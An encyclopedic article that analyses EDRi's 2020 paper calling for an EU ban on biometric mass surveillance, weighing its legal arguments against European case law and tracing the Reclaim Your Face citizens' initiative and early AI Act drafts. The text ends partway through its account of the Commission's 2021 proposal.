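# EDRi's 2020 paper "Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance"

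## What the paper defines and what it asks to be banned

*Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020), by Ella Jakubowska and Diego Naranjo, is a 40-page policy paper from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of civil-society organisations that work on privacy and freedom online. In the paper, published on 13 May 2020, EDRi called on the European Union and its member states to permanently end the use of facial recognition and similar techniques in public spaces wherever they could lead to mass surveillance. Jakubowska was EDRi's policy and campaigns officer and Naranjo its head of policy (Weiss 2020). They worked with member groups such as Access Now and Privacy International and with the law professor Douwe Korff, and 28 organisations took part in a consultation. The launch announcement, EDRi's *Ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2020), credits the call to "44 civil society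 organisations", which was the size of the whole network rather than the number of groups that worked on the text.

EDRi wrote the paper in response to the EU's first step towards a law on artificial intelligence. In January 2020 the news site Euractiv obtained a draft policy paper of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, one option in the draft was to ban facial recognition in public spaces for a fixed period, perhaps three to five years, while regulators developed ways to assess its risks. TechRadar's *EU calls for five year ban on facial recognition* added that security projects and research could have been exempt. The Commission never favoured this option. Its officials wrote in the same draft that a ban "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology", as Fortune (2020) reported,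 and they had removed the option by 21 January, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*.

The final text, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), appeared on 19 February. The Commission now classed remote biometric identification as "high risk", which meant mandatory checks but no ban. It also promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances that might justify such use. Naranjo criticised the decision the same day (Statewatch, *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*). EDRi released its paper while the Commission was still collecting public comments.

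### How a camera recognises a face

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, measures its features, and compares the extracted measurements with those from other faces, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights explained in its study of police use, FRA (2019). The extracted measurements are called a template. The software scores how alike two templates are, and the operator decides how high the score must be to count as a match. A match is therefore a judgement of probability, and Biometric Update noted that FRA advised authorities to take the margin of error into account.

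Verification compares a person with one stored record, as when a phone unlocks or an airport gate checks a traveller against a passport photo. Identification compares a person with many records. To find people on a police watchlist, a camera at a station entrance has to make a template of every passer-by and check each one against the list, so a search for one suspect processes the faces of everybody present. Few of them can avoid this because, as FRA wrote in *Facial images as a unique biometric identifier in EU law*, people cannot change their faces or easily hide them.

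Jakubowska and Naranjo base their case on three EU laws. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, binds EU bodies at all times and member states when they apply EU law. Article 52(1) permits limits on a right only if they are necessary and proportionate, which means they must serve a legitimate aim, be the least intrusive means that works, and do no more harm than good. No limit may infringe the "essence" of a right, meaning its core.

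The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most handling of personal data by companies and public bodies. Article 9 prohibits them from processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, with exceptions such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED) is the GDPR's counterpart for police and other criminal-justice authorities. They may process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and they cannot rely on consent as a legal basis.

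### The definitions

Jakubowska and Naranjo adopt the GDPR's definition of biometric data in Article 4(14): personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Their own umbrella term, "biometric processing", covers recognition, identification, authentication, detection "or other related terms", as well as the collection and storage of biometric data that have not yet been processed.

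"Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance" covers software that guesses emotions or infers behaviour in a crowd as well as software that matches faces. It does not separate these activities, partly because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, holds that a system can identify someone without knowing their name, as long as it can tell them from others.

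"Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance" defines mass surveillance as any monitoring, tracking or other processing of personal data that is "not performed in a “targeted” way against a specific individual". This covers processing the data of individuals in an indiscriminate or general manner, "or of groups". (The published definition misprints "indiscriminate" as "incriminate".) The paper takes its test of targeting from the Council of Europe and adds FRA's explanation that untargeted surveillance begins without prior suspicion.

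"Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance" broadens UNESCO's description of public space as a place "open and accessible to all peoples". It includes streets, parks and hospitals, as well as shopping centres, stadiums and public transport, whoever owns them. It also includes online spaces, which brings in Clearview AI, a company that collected people's photos from social media and sold face searches to police.

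EDRi wants to end biometric processing in these places "wherever it has the effect or potential effect to establish mass surveillance", even if the operator means well. The same rule would apply to police forces, local councils, schools and companies. It would also apply regardless of the technology used, because EDRi argues that mass surveillance does the same damage to rights whether an algorithm or "a team of humans reviewing video footage" carries it out. This argument explains why the paper doesn't list banned products, which manufacturers could design around. But it fits poorly with the paper's own definitions, because people watching a screen perform no technical processing and so produce no biometric data in the GDPR's sense.

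### Where the boundary runs

Unlocking one's own phone is outside the ban. The authors' reason is that it does not affect anyone's ability to enjoy public spaces.

The ban also excludes targeted police checks, but these are illegal unless they meet all four of the following safeguards. The first is the Charter's test of strict necessity and proportionality. The second is a public law precise enough for people to foresee when police may use the technology, with rules on how long police keep the data and when they destroy data about people who were not the target. The third is protection against abuse, which requires individual, reasonable suspicion of involvement in a serious crime or threat, an impact assessment beforehand, open criteria for watchlists, and authorisation and oversight by an independent judge or administrative body. Police must also notify everyone whose data they captured,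 even if they took no further action against them. The fourth is the security of the data against theft and tampering.

A live camera that scans a crowd for one named suspect is harder to classify. The paper's safeguards seem to allow for it, since they mention watchlists and the data of people who are not the target. Yet the paper also says that untargeted processing in a public space "obscures the possibility of targeted use", because random passers-by are always present. It mentions police with a watchlist at a football match, but only as an example of uncertainty about whether the GDPR or the LED applies. The scan is mass surveillance if judged by whom the camera scans, but a targeted check if judged by whom the police are looking for. The first reading fits the rest of the paper better, because nobody suspects the crowd of anything. A legislator who wanted an exception for named suspects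 could still use the safeguards to argue for one.

"Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance" stretches its definition further to include iBorderCtrl, a set of research projects on the Hungarian, Greek and Latvian borders funded by the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. One project used automated analysis of biometric data to predict whether people seeking to enter the EU were lying. iBorderCtrl ended in August 2019, and documents released under freedom-of-information rules showed that no real travellers had taken part in the Greek pilots. The paper concedes that such a system does not indiscriminately process the data of passers-by, but still counts it as mass surveillance.

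The paper gives two reasons for treating a biometric system as mass surveillance. The first is that the system does not target "specific individuals of lawful interest". An automated passport gate would also meet that standard, since it checks every traveller without suspicion, and EDRi does not say whether it accepts this. The second is that the technology involves watching people under an unequal balance of power and is "generally targeted against marginalised individuals". The same system is then mass surveillance both for singling out nobody and for singling out a group, which the words "or of groups" in the definition barely allow.

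EDRi's shorter publications did not settle the definition. In EDRi's *Ban Biometric mass Surveillance!*, a companion explainer written as a chat between friends, a system is mass surveillance when it uses the biometric data of anyone who happens to be in a public space. iBorderCtrl would not meet that definition, and neither would one of the explainer's own examples, a Polish app that made people in quarantine prove with a selfie that they were at home. EDRi's *Biometric mass surveillance explainer* (December 2020) covered "arbitrarily-targeted" systems as well as untargeted ones, a definition that fits iBorderCtrl better.

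On any reading, the paper's definition covers a camera that identifies everyone in a street, but its outer limits vary with the wording. The formal demand refers to an effect or potential effect, while other passages include processing that could lead to "a sense of mass surveillance" or contribute to "a perception" of it. Almost any visible camera might contribute to such a perception, and a court would find that much harder to judge than whether a system tracks people. EU legislators later chose narrower terms.

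### The six demands

The authors divide the call into six actions and name who should carry out each.

1. Member states should immediately halt all biometric processing in public spaces that could amount to mass surveillance, and the European Council, where national leaders meet, should debate its effect on rights.
2. Member states should publicly disclose every existing and planned deployment of this kind, under the auspices of the EDPB and national data protection authorities.
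3. Member states should drop planned laws that would establish such processing, and allow only targeted, proportionate identification checks with effective remedies against abuse.
4. The Commission, in particular its home affairs department, should stop funding biometric programmes that could contribute to mass surveillance. EU bodies that advise or support operations, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex, should ensure that member states cannot use the technology to abuse rights.
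5. The Commission should review all EU laws on biometrics that contribute to mass surveillance, with advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), and then recast them, repeal them or issue guidance on safeguards.
6. The Commission should put in place "an immediate and indefinite ban", through legislation, by other means and, if necessary, by taking member states to court.

The sixth demand includes legal action against member states because EDRi holds that biometric mass surveillance is already illegal. In its view, a new statute would mostly enforce existing law. The second demand responds to FRA's finding that only limited information was available on where most EU countries were using or testing live facial recognition.

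EDRi called for an indefinite ban, which set it apart from its nearest allies. In June 2020 the EDPS, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, backed a moratorium on automated recognition in public spaces. According to eucrim, deployment could follow once the EU had held a democratic debate and put a full legal framework in place. EDRi made no provision for later deployment. It rejected the White Paper's risk categories outright and wrote that the Commission would not "risk assess" genocide or torture either. The comparison persuades only readers who already accept that every instance of biometric mass surveillance violates the core of a right.

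In addition to its six demands, the paper encourages the EU to stop funding all biometric projects based on predicting behaviour. That request would have covered iBorderCtrl even if the project did not count as mass surveillance.

### The 15 countries and the 80 per cent

Jakubowska and Naranjo open their introduction by stating that at least 15 European countries had experimented with biometric technologies in public spaces for purposes that lead to mass surveillance. A footnote lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. It gives no source for the individual countries.

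Of the 15 countries, 12 were in the EU when the paper appeared. Serbia and Switzerland were not members, and the UK had left on 31 January 2020. EDRi's launch announcement dates the count to the end of 2019, when the UK was still a member and the figure would have been 13. Weiss wrongly wrote of "at least 15 EU member states", and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre repeated the error by reposting the article on its site as FindBiometrics' *Digital Rights Group Asks EU to Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020). EDRi's own wording, carried by EUbusiness (2020), was "15 European countries", and CPO Magazine also used that phrase.

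*Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* opens with another, weaker figure, that "over 80% of Europeans are against sharing their facial image with authorities", and cites a tweet by FRA. The tweet gave early results from a survey of more than 35,000 people, which an FRA official had presented in Brussels on 3 March 2020. *EU Citizens Reluctant to Share their Biometric Data with Public Authorities* (2020) reported that 17% of people in the EU were willing to share a facial image with public administration for identification purposes. The "over 80%" figure counts everyone who did not say they were willing as being against it.

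FRA published the question in *Your rights matter* (2020) on 18 June, five weeks after EDRi's paper. Interviewers asked which types of personal information people would "be willing to provide to use a service" offered by a private company or by public administration. Respondents could choose any number of items from a list that ranged from home address to political views and included "Your facial image for identity purposes". Interviewers did not ask about cameras in public places or about the police. Respondents who didn't choose the facial image were not stating opposition to anything. Only 63% were willing to give public administration their home address, but few would conclude that 37% of Europeans oppose the authorities knowing where they live.

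The survey does show reluctance, with wide differences between countries. In Cyprus, 65% of people would share a facial image with public administration, compared with 9% in Germany. But Joanna Goodey, the FRA official who presented the figures, said that answers depend on context. People tend to agree when asked about using facial recognition against terrorism and to disagree when asked about their own data. The year before, FRA had written in *Fundamental rights implications of using live facial recognition* that there was no detailed EU-wide assessment of how intrusive people find the technology. Its best evidence was a 2015 survey of 1,227 non-EU nationals at border crossings, of whom 18% called giving a facial image very intrusive and 26% called it humiliating.

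## The argument that biometric mass surveillance is already illegal

Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that European law already prohibits biometric mass surveillance and that governments and companies carry it out anyway. They rely on the EU laws described above and on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states, including the UK. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the Convention, while the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the Charter. The courts have largely accepted the first of the argument's five premises, have not settled the second, and have given the third little support.

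### 1. Scanning a crowd treats everyone in it as a suspect and deters people from speaking and assembling

Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that the authorities need reasonable suspicion of a person before watching them. A camera that checks every passer-by against a watchlist puts the whole public in what they call "a perpetual line up". They add that people who expect to be watched behave differently, and cite the German Federal Constitutional Court's Census judgment of 1983. The court reasoned that people who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may stay away, which harms democracy as well as the individual.

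Against this premise, a commentator in the UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* argues that nobody would object if police posted scores of officers with perfect memories at a public event to look out for 800 wanted people, and asks why a computer shouldn't do the same job faster and more cheaply. The Census judgment does not fully answer this argument. The German judges were worried about records that the state keeps and passes on, whereas British police systems almost immediately delete the data of people who do not match. The judges also let most of the census go ahead and struck down only some provisions, mainly on sharing the data between authorities. They reasoned about deterrence without measuring it, and Jakubowska and Naranjo also give no figures for how many people cameras keep away from demonstrations.

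EDRi replies that deletion comes too late. In comments to the EU's data protection authorities, EDRi (2022) pointed out that the police must compare every face with the list before discarding it. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales took a similar view in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a challenge by the Cardiff campaigner Edward Bridges to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The judges refused to treat the technology like ordinary photography or CCTV because it was new, processed sensitive data automatically, and captured large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

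In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the point about deterrence, writing that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on free expression and assembly. Live scanning therefore interferes with fundamental rights, as the first premise requires. But the law permits many such interferences, so the argument must also show that live scanning is not among them.

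### 2. It is never the least intrusive means, so it fails the test of necessity and proportionality

Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that untargeted biometric processing in public threatens people's rights so much that it can never be the least intrusive option. This does not follow. The least-intrusive requirement compares a measure with other ways of achieving the same aim, so a very intrusive measure can meet it if nothing milder would work. Whether the intrusion is worth it is a separate question.

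The judges in *Bridges* considered that question for two deployments in Cardiff. The first, on a shopping street in December 2017, led to two arrests. At the second, a defence exhibition in March 2018, the system identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. Bridges had been near the cameras both times, but he was not on a watchlist and no officer saw his data. The Court of Appeal found that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was negligible. It also refused to multiply that effect by the number of people scanned, which its summary put at around 500,000 over some 50 deployments. EDRi, by contrast, considers the number of people affected a large part of the harm.

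The ruling is weaker evidence against EDRi than it looks. South Wales Police lost the case because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not need to rule on proportionality and did so only because it had heard the arguments. Bridges' lawyers had not argued that a less intrusive measure was available. The judges added that they might have to weigh the effect on everyone if a case challenged a general policy rather than two deployments.

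In 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a London youth worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. But they had argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. They did not dispute its proportionality or claim that the technology was unlawful in principle. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, noted that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

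EDRi has found firmer support within the EU. In its 2023 guidelines on police facial recognition, which the European Court of Human Rights quoted in *Glukhin*, the EDPB told authorities to examine alternatives such as extra staff, more frequent patrols or better street lighting. It also read the LED's phrase "strictly necessary" as excluding any general or systematic processing, and repeated its 2021 view that remote biometric identification in public spaces has no place in a democratic society. It did accept some other uses that need not involve scanning a crowd. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reported that the EDPB considered automated border control and the identification of abducted children compatible with EU law.

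The guidelines do not bind judges, but the Court of Justice has also read the LED strictly. In January 2023 it ruled in a Bulgarian case, C-205/21, that police may not systematically take biometric and genetic data from people accused of an intentional offence without checking whether this is strictly necessary. It is hard to see how police could skip this check for people who are not accused of anything. A government could answer that the Bulgarian police stored the data, while a live camera discards most of what it captures. No EU court has yet decided whether that difference is enough.

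### 3. It infringes the essence of privacy and violates dignity, so no aim can justify it

This premise matters most to the argument for a ban without exceptions. If scanning a crowd infringes the core of a right, Article 52(1) of the Charter rules it out even when the police are looking for a kidnapped child or a terrorist.

Jakubowska and Naranjo rely on *Schrems I* (2015), in which the Court of Justice held that general access by public authorities to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. They reason that blanket, real-time surveillance of people's faces must do the same. A year earlier, however, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the same court considered an EU law requiring telecoms companies to retain records of everyone's communications. It annulled the law as disproportionate but found the essence of privacy unharmed, because the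 companies kept details such as who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Jakubowska and Naranjo acknowledge this in a footnote. They also cite *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), which concerned the indefinite storage of fingerprints and DNA from people who had not been convicted. The European Court of Human Rights found the practice disproportionate, a judgment that, as in *Digital Rights Ireland*, involves weighing one interest against another.

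A face scan reveals who was in a place at a given time. In that respect it is more like the phone records than the content of a conversation. Jakubowska and Naranjo reply that facial data belong to a specially protected category and that people in public spaces are also expressing opinions and meeting others. The reply has some force, since a camera at a demonstration records political activity. But it shows that the interference is serious, not that it reaches the core of the right.

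Later rulings have made the premise harder to defend. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided in October 2020, the Court of Justice confirmed that governments may not order the general retention of communications and location data to fight ordinary crime. But it allowed such retention, for a limited period and subject to independent review, when a state faces a serious threat to national security. The court could not have allowed this if indiscriminate collection always infringed the essence of privacy.

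The Strasbourg court reached a similar result in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*. EDRi cited the court's first judgment in the case, from 2018, as part of the case law against mass surveillance. In May 2021 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, held that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards at every stage. The UK lost because its safeguards were inadequate. For example, it did not require independent authorisation for bulk interception.

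*Glukhin* is the closest case to EDRi's subject. Russian police found pictures on Telegram, a messaging service, of Nikolay Glukhin demonstrating alone in the Moscow underground. They identified him in less than two days and arrested him several days later, apparently with the help of live facial recognition cameras in the underground. His offence was failing to notify the authorities in advance. The European Court of Human Rights found that the police had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and it demanded the highest level of justification for live facial recognition. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech group that had also worked on EDRi's paper, intervened to warn the judges about biometric mass surveillance. The judges declined to decide whether facial recognition could be justified in general, but they called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, which Strasbourg Observers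 (2024) also emphasised.

The appeal to dignity has a different problem. Article 1 of the Charter makes dignity inviolable, so nobody can justify violating it. But Jakubowska and Naranjo say surveillance violates dignity because it uses people's characteristics against them in ways that are "not justified or proportionate". If the violation depends on a lack of proportionality, the dignity argument is not separate from the second premise. They also cite the EDPS, who objects to turning faces into objects for algorithms to process. That objection doesn't depend on proportionality, but it would apply equally to a passport gate.

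### 4. Passers-by cannot freely consent

Explicit consent is one of the GDPR's exceptions, but Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that people cannot freely consent to a camera in a street or station they have to use, because they could refuse only by staying away. This premise is the least disputed of the five. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, advises in its guidelines that public authorities should not normally rely on consent for facial recognition, because they hold too much power over the people concerned.

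The argument from consent has limited reach, because police do not rely on consent under the Law Enforcement Directive and other bodies can use the GDPR's remaining exceptions. Jakubowska and Naranjo write that police who scan a football crowd would need the crowd's consent under the GDPR, but this claim overlooks those exceptions. They reply more fully that the exceptions also require proportionality, so the case again depends on the second premise.

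### What the Ampère high school case proves

Jakubowska and Naranjo apply their reasoning in most detail to a high school in Marseille. The Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region planned a year-long trial of facial recognition at the entrance of the Ampère school, and another at a school in Nice. The system was meant to help security staff keep out strangers and get students through the gates faster. In July 2019 the region asked the French data protection authority, the CNIL, for its view.

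Jakubowska and Naranjo accept that controlling who enters a school is a legitimate aim. They find the system unnecessary because identity badges would be enough, as the CNIL had pointed out. They find it disproportionate because it would have subjected minors to intrusive data collection just to control entry. The region relied on the consent of students and parents, but students depend on the authority that was asking for it. On severity, they warn that the system could create mistrust and put pressure on those who opt out. At a Polish school that used biometrics to serve lunch, pupils who refused had to wait until 600 others had collected their food.

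The CNIL objected to the plan, and in February 2020 the administrative court in Marseille annulled the region's decision. The court agreed that the students' consent was not freely given and that the region had not shown why badges would be insufficient. It also found that the region lacked the power to make the decision.

Only part of this reasoning applies to police scanning faces in the street. The decisive point in Marseille was that a badge works as well as a face scan. A wanted person will not present a badge, so a court would have to compare the cameras with patrols, tip-offs or ordinary investigation, none of which is an obvious substitute. The finding on consent doesn't directly apply to police, who don't rely on consent. Catching a violent offender is also a more important aim than shortening a queue. But street scanning is harder to justify in one respect, because a school knows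 its students and can ask them to enrol, while a street camera scans people who may not know it is there.

### 5. Existing law forbids it, but enforcement has failed, so the EU needs an explicit ban

EDRi and its allies wanted a ban even though they considered biometric mass surveillance already illegal. They explained why most clearly in *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), an open letter from 52 organisations to the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders. They wrote that operators misuse the exception for consent, that authorities apply the test of strict necessity poorly, and that campaigners have to challenge each system separately. In Italy, campaigners got a system in Como shut down, but Turin then introduced the same kind of system. EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* described the Como cameras as a way to detect "loitering"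 in an area that included a park where hundreds of migrants had once been stranded.

The premise is coherent because existing law has to be applied to each system, usually after installation, while a ban would settle the question in advance. But the letter mentions Denmark, where national legislation permits facial recognition of football spectators. EDRi considers that use contrary to the Charter, but until a court agrees, it is an example of disputed law rather than poor enforcement. Jakubowska and Naranjo conclude that the practice is illegal, but they are less certain in places, where they refer to "legal grey areas" and urge the EU to review whether its laws are sufficient.

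A ban would not fix every enforcement failure, because the same authorities, which EDRi describes as short of money and staff, would have to enforce it. People could also take a ban to mean that whatever it leaves out is lawful. EDRi tried to prevent this in 2022 by stating that uses outside its proposed prohibitions were not automatically acceptable.

### Would accurate systems be better or worse?

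Jakubowska and Naranjo write that mass surveillance is a problem if it is inaccurate, but "if it is 100% accurate, it can be even worse". They reason that a flawless system would single out particular groups more effectively.

*Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* cites *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for the claim that the technology misidentifies women of colour more often. Buolamwini and Gebru gave three commercial programs 1,270 photos of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries and had the programs classify each face as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. This was strong evidence of bias in gender classification, but the study did not test identification.

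Better evidence for EDRi's claim had been available since December 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others, though the most accurate identification algorithms showed much smaller differences.

More recent British tests show that differences in false matches between ethnic groups depend heavily on the match threshold the operator sets. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, but more false matches for black people at lower ones. The laboratory also tested the software that searches the UK's national police image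 database, and the results, which the Home Office published in December 2025, were worse. At a lower threshold, searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of black subjects, including 9.9% of black women.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts when few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. EDRi raised this problem, known as the base rate fallacy, in 2022. South Wales Police's procedures, quoted in *Bridges*, set a ceiling of one false alert in 1,000. That ceiling would permit 500 false alerts among 500,000 scanned faces, while the force's watchlists held only 400 to 800 people.

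Real cases illustrate both halves of EDRi's claim. In February 2024 a police camera near London Bridge matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. According to the High Court, officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Glukhin suffered because the police identified the right man. But accuracy makes things worse only when the search is unjustified. If police are looking for a missing child, fewer errors are better. Errors are therefore a reason to suspend or improve a system, but the case for a permanent ban has to rest on what the police do with correct matches.

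### Strict rules instead of a ban

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, favoured regulation. After *Bridges*, ICO (2020) called it "challenging" to balance privacy against the technology that police need, and called for a clear legal framework so that the public could trust the police. The Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 is an example of such rules. As the High Court described it, officers may use live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy restricts who can be on a watchlist and requires senior approval. Before each deployment, officers must assess whether it is proportionate, including its effect on protest.

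The argument for rules of this kind is that they set limits a court can check. *Bridges* exposed two gaps, and six years later the High Court could examine whether the Metropolitan Police's policy had avoided them. Rules also keep the technology available for searches that most people would support. But rules can be weak. The Metropolitan Police's policy falls short of the safeguards that Jakubowska and Naranjo require even for targeted checks, which include individual suspicion of a serious crime and authorisation by an independent body.

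EDRi's refusal to "risk-assess" such surveillance depends on the third premise, but its warning about function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the original one, does not. Jakubowska and Naranjo point out that European governments first collected communications records in bulk to find terrorists and later used them for crimes such as burglary. In Moscow, police used cameras in the underground against a man who had committed only an administrative offence, which is not a crime under Russian law. In October 2026, The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reported on British government plans to use live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement. The campaign group the3million warned that errors in immigration records could cause people to be wrongly flagged.

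Legislators would have to vote publicly to repeal a ban, whereas the Metropolitan Police can revise its own policy. This is a practical reason to prefer a ban, even for someone who thinks a few searches of a crowd could be justified.

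## The Reclaim Your Face campaign and its effect on the negotiations

EDRi took its demand to the public in November 2020, six months after publishing the paper, when twelve civil-society groups launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign for an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance. By 13 November it had more than 5,000 signatures, according to EPIC's *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020). Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* mentioned the groups' earlier successes in Italy, Greece, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Serbia.

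EUbusiness reported that the coalition had 22 members in January 2021. By August 2022 it had 76, and football supporters, a Roma and Sinti rights group, LGBTQ+ campaigners and the trade union federation UNI Europa had joined the digital rights groups. Jakubowska, who wrote the paper with Naranjo, spoke for the campaign, and Naranjo was one of two official representatives of its citizens' initiative.

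### Why the demand came to cover "arbitrarily targeted" surveillance

In its December 2020 explainer, EDRi added "arbitrarily-targeted" processing to the paper's definition. It gave no reason, but one of the explainer's examples suggests one. EDRi wrote that in 2020 Slovenian police used facial recognition and social media monitoring against anyone who attended a legitimate protest. Without the addition, police could argue that a ban on untargeted surveillance did not apply because they were targeting a group, even if they suspected none of the protesters of a crime.

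The paper had left open whether a search for particular people can be biometric mass surveillance, but another example in the explainer shows that EDRi thinks it can. In 2019 Belgian police used cameras at Brussels airport to compare every visitor with a watchlist. EDRi classed this as biometric mass surveillance, so its classification depends on whom the cameras scan.

The new wording is weak because somebody has to decide what is arbitrary. A police force that scans for football fans with stadium bans would say it had good reason to target them. The text of the citizens' initiative, reproduced in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, left further room for argument. Its main request was to prohibit indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses of biometrics that can lead to "unlawful mass surveillance", insofar as they can interfere with rights unnecessarily or disproportionately.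 Read literally, this would leave courts to weigh each system, much as they do now. The annex contained a firmer request, for an explicit prohibition of biometric identification and profiling in public spaces, including online, on the grounds that these practices are inherently disproportionate.

The organisers also conceded more in the annex than Jakubowska and Naranjo had in the paper. They wrote that the Law Enforcement Directive lets member states permit biometric mass surveillance in national law, although they thought such laws would breach other obligations. This discretion is a better argument for new legislation than the claim that the practice is already illegal everywhere. However, they repeated the paper's weakest statistic, telling signatories that 83% of Europeans oppose sharing their face data with authorities.

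### The citizens' initiative

A European Citizens' Initiative allows people to ask the Commission for a new law. It needs one million signatures within 12 months, and at least seven member states must each reach a minimum based on their number of seats in the European Parliament. The Commission then has six months to respond. Wahl (2021) explains in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance* that the Commission may refuse the request if it gives its reasons. Even a million signatures would therefore not have guaranteed a ban.

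The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. Registration meant only that the request was legally admissible, since officials do not assess its merits at that stage. Signature collection opened on 17 February 2021 and was due to end a year later, but the Commission extended it to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic.

Signing took more effort than signing an ordinary online petition. Only EU nationals old enough to vote in European elections could sign, and national authorities had to be able to verify them. Germans had to give their address and date of birth, while Italians had to give the number of an identity document. The organisers listed €46,786 in funding up to August 2021, all but €2,000 of it from EDRi.

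Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives a final count of 78,092 signatures, which is less than 8% of the number needed. Almost 30,000 came from Germany, where the Chaos Computer Club and two other EDRi members led the campaign. Germany has less than a fifth of the EU's population but supplied more than a third of the signatures, so support was low elsewhere.

In *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), Reclaim Your Face's organisers attributed the low number of signatures to their refusal on principle to buy targeted advertising on social media, and to the pandemic, which had made it hard to collect signatures in the street. They pointed out that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and that all six had used targeted ads. But they did not say how many of the other 84 had also used them, so the comparison cannot show how much the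 ads helped. The organisers' existing audience was also too small. By their own count, the member organisations represented over half a million supporters. Even if every signature had come from this group, fewer than one in six would have signed.

The pandemic explains less of the initiative's failure to reach a million signatures. By 1 April 2021, six weeks after opening and with much of Europe under restrictions, it already had 43,500 signatures, according to *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices*. It gained fewer than 35,000 in the following 16 months, when volunteers could increasingly work outdoors. Even at its opening pace, it would have reached only a little over half a million by the deadline. Two other initiatives, one against the trade in shark fins and one against testing cosmetics on animals, each passed a million signatures in collection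 periods that overlapped with the campaign's.

When the coalition later accepted an award for its work, it said that it represented "over a million people across the EU" who want a ban (Reclaim Your Face, 2024). The initiative's result gives little support to that statement, but it does not show that Europeans reject a ban either, because most of them probably never heard of the initiative.

### From the leaked draft to the December 2023 deal

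The campaign won support from politicians. In January 2021, 62 organisations asked the Commission to include "red lines" in its planned law on AI, including one against biometric mass surveillance. On 8 March, 116 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) backed this request in a letter, as eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* reported. The MEPs wanted the law to allow for bans on uses of AI that violate fundamental rights. According to EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021), Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was among those who led the letter. He later became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act.

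A draft of the law that leaked on 13 April prohibited AI systems for indiscriminate surveillance but exempted public authorities that acted to protect public security. Two days later Patrick Breyer (2021), a German Pirate Party MEP who supported the campaign, and 39 colleagues wrote to the Commission, objecting that governments use this same ground to justify mass surveillance. Separate articles in the draft regulated biometric identification in public spaces without banning it, and the MEPs feared that these could be read as a new legal basis for the practice.

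The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April, banned real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement (Article 5(1)(d)). RBI means identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database, and real-time systems do this live or without significant delay. Police could still use real-time RBI for three purposes: to find missing children and other victims, to prevent an attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. The third exception covered 32 categories of offence and applied only if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A member state that wanted to use the exceptions would have to pass detailed national rules, and police would need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.

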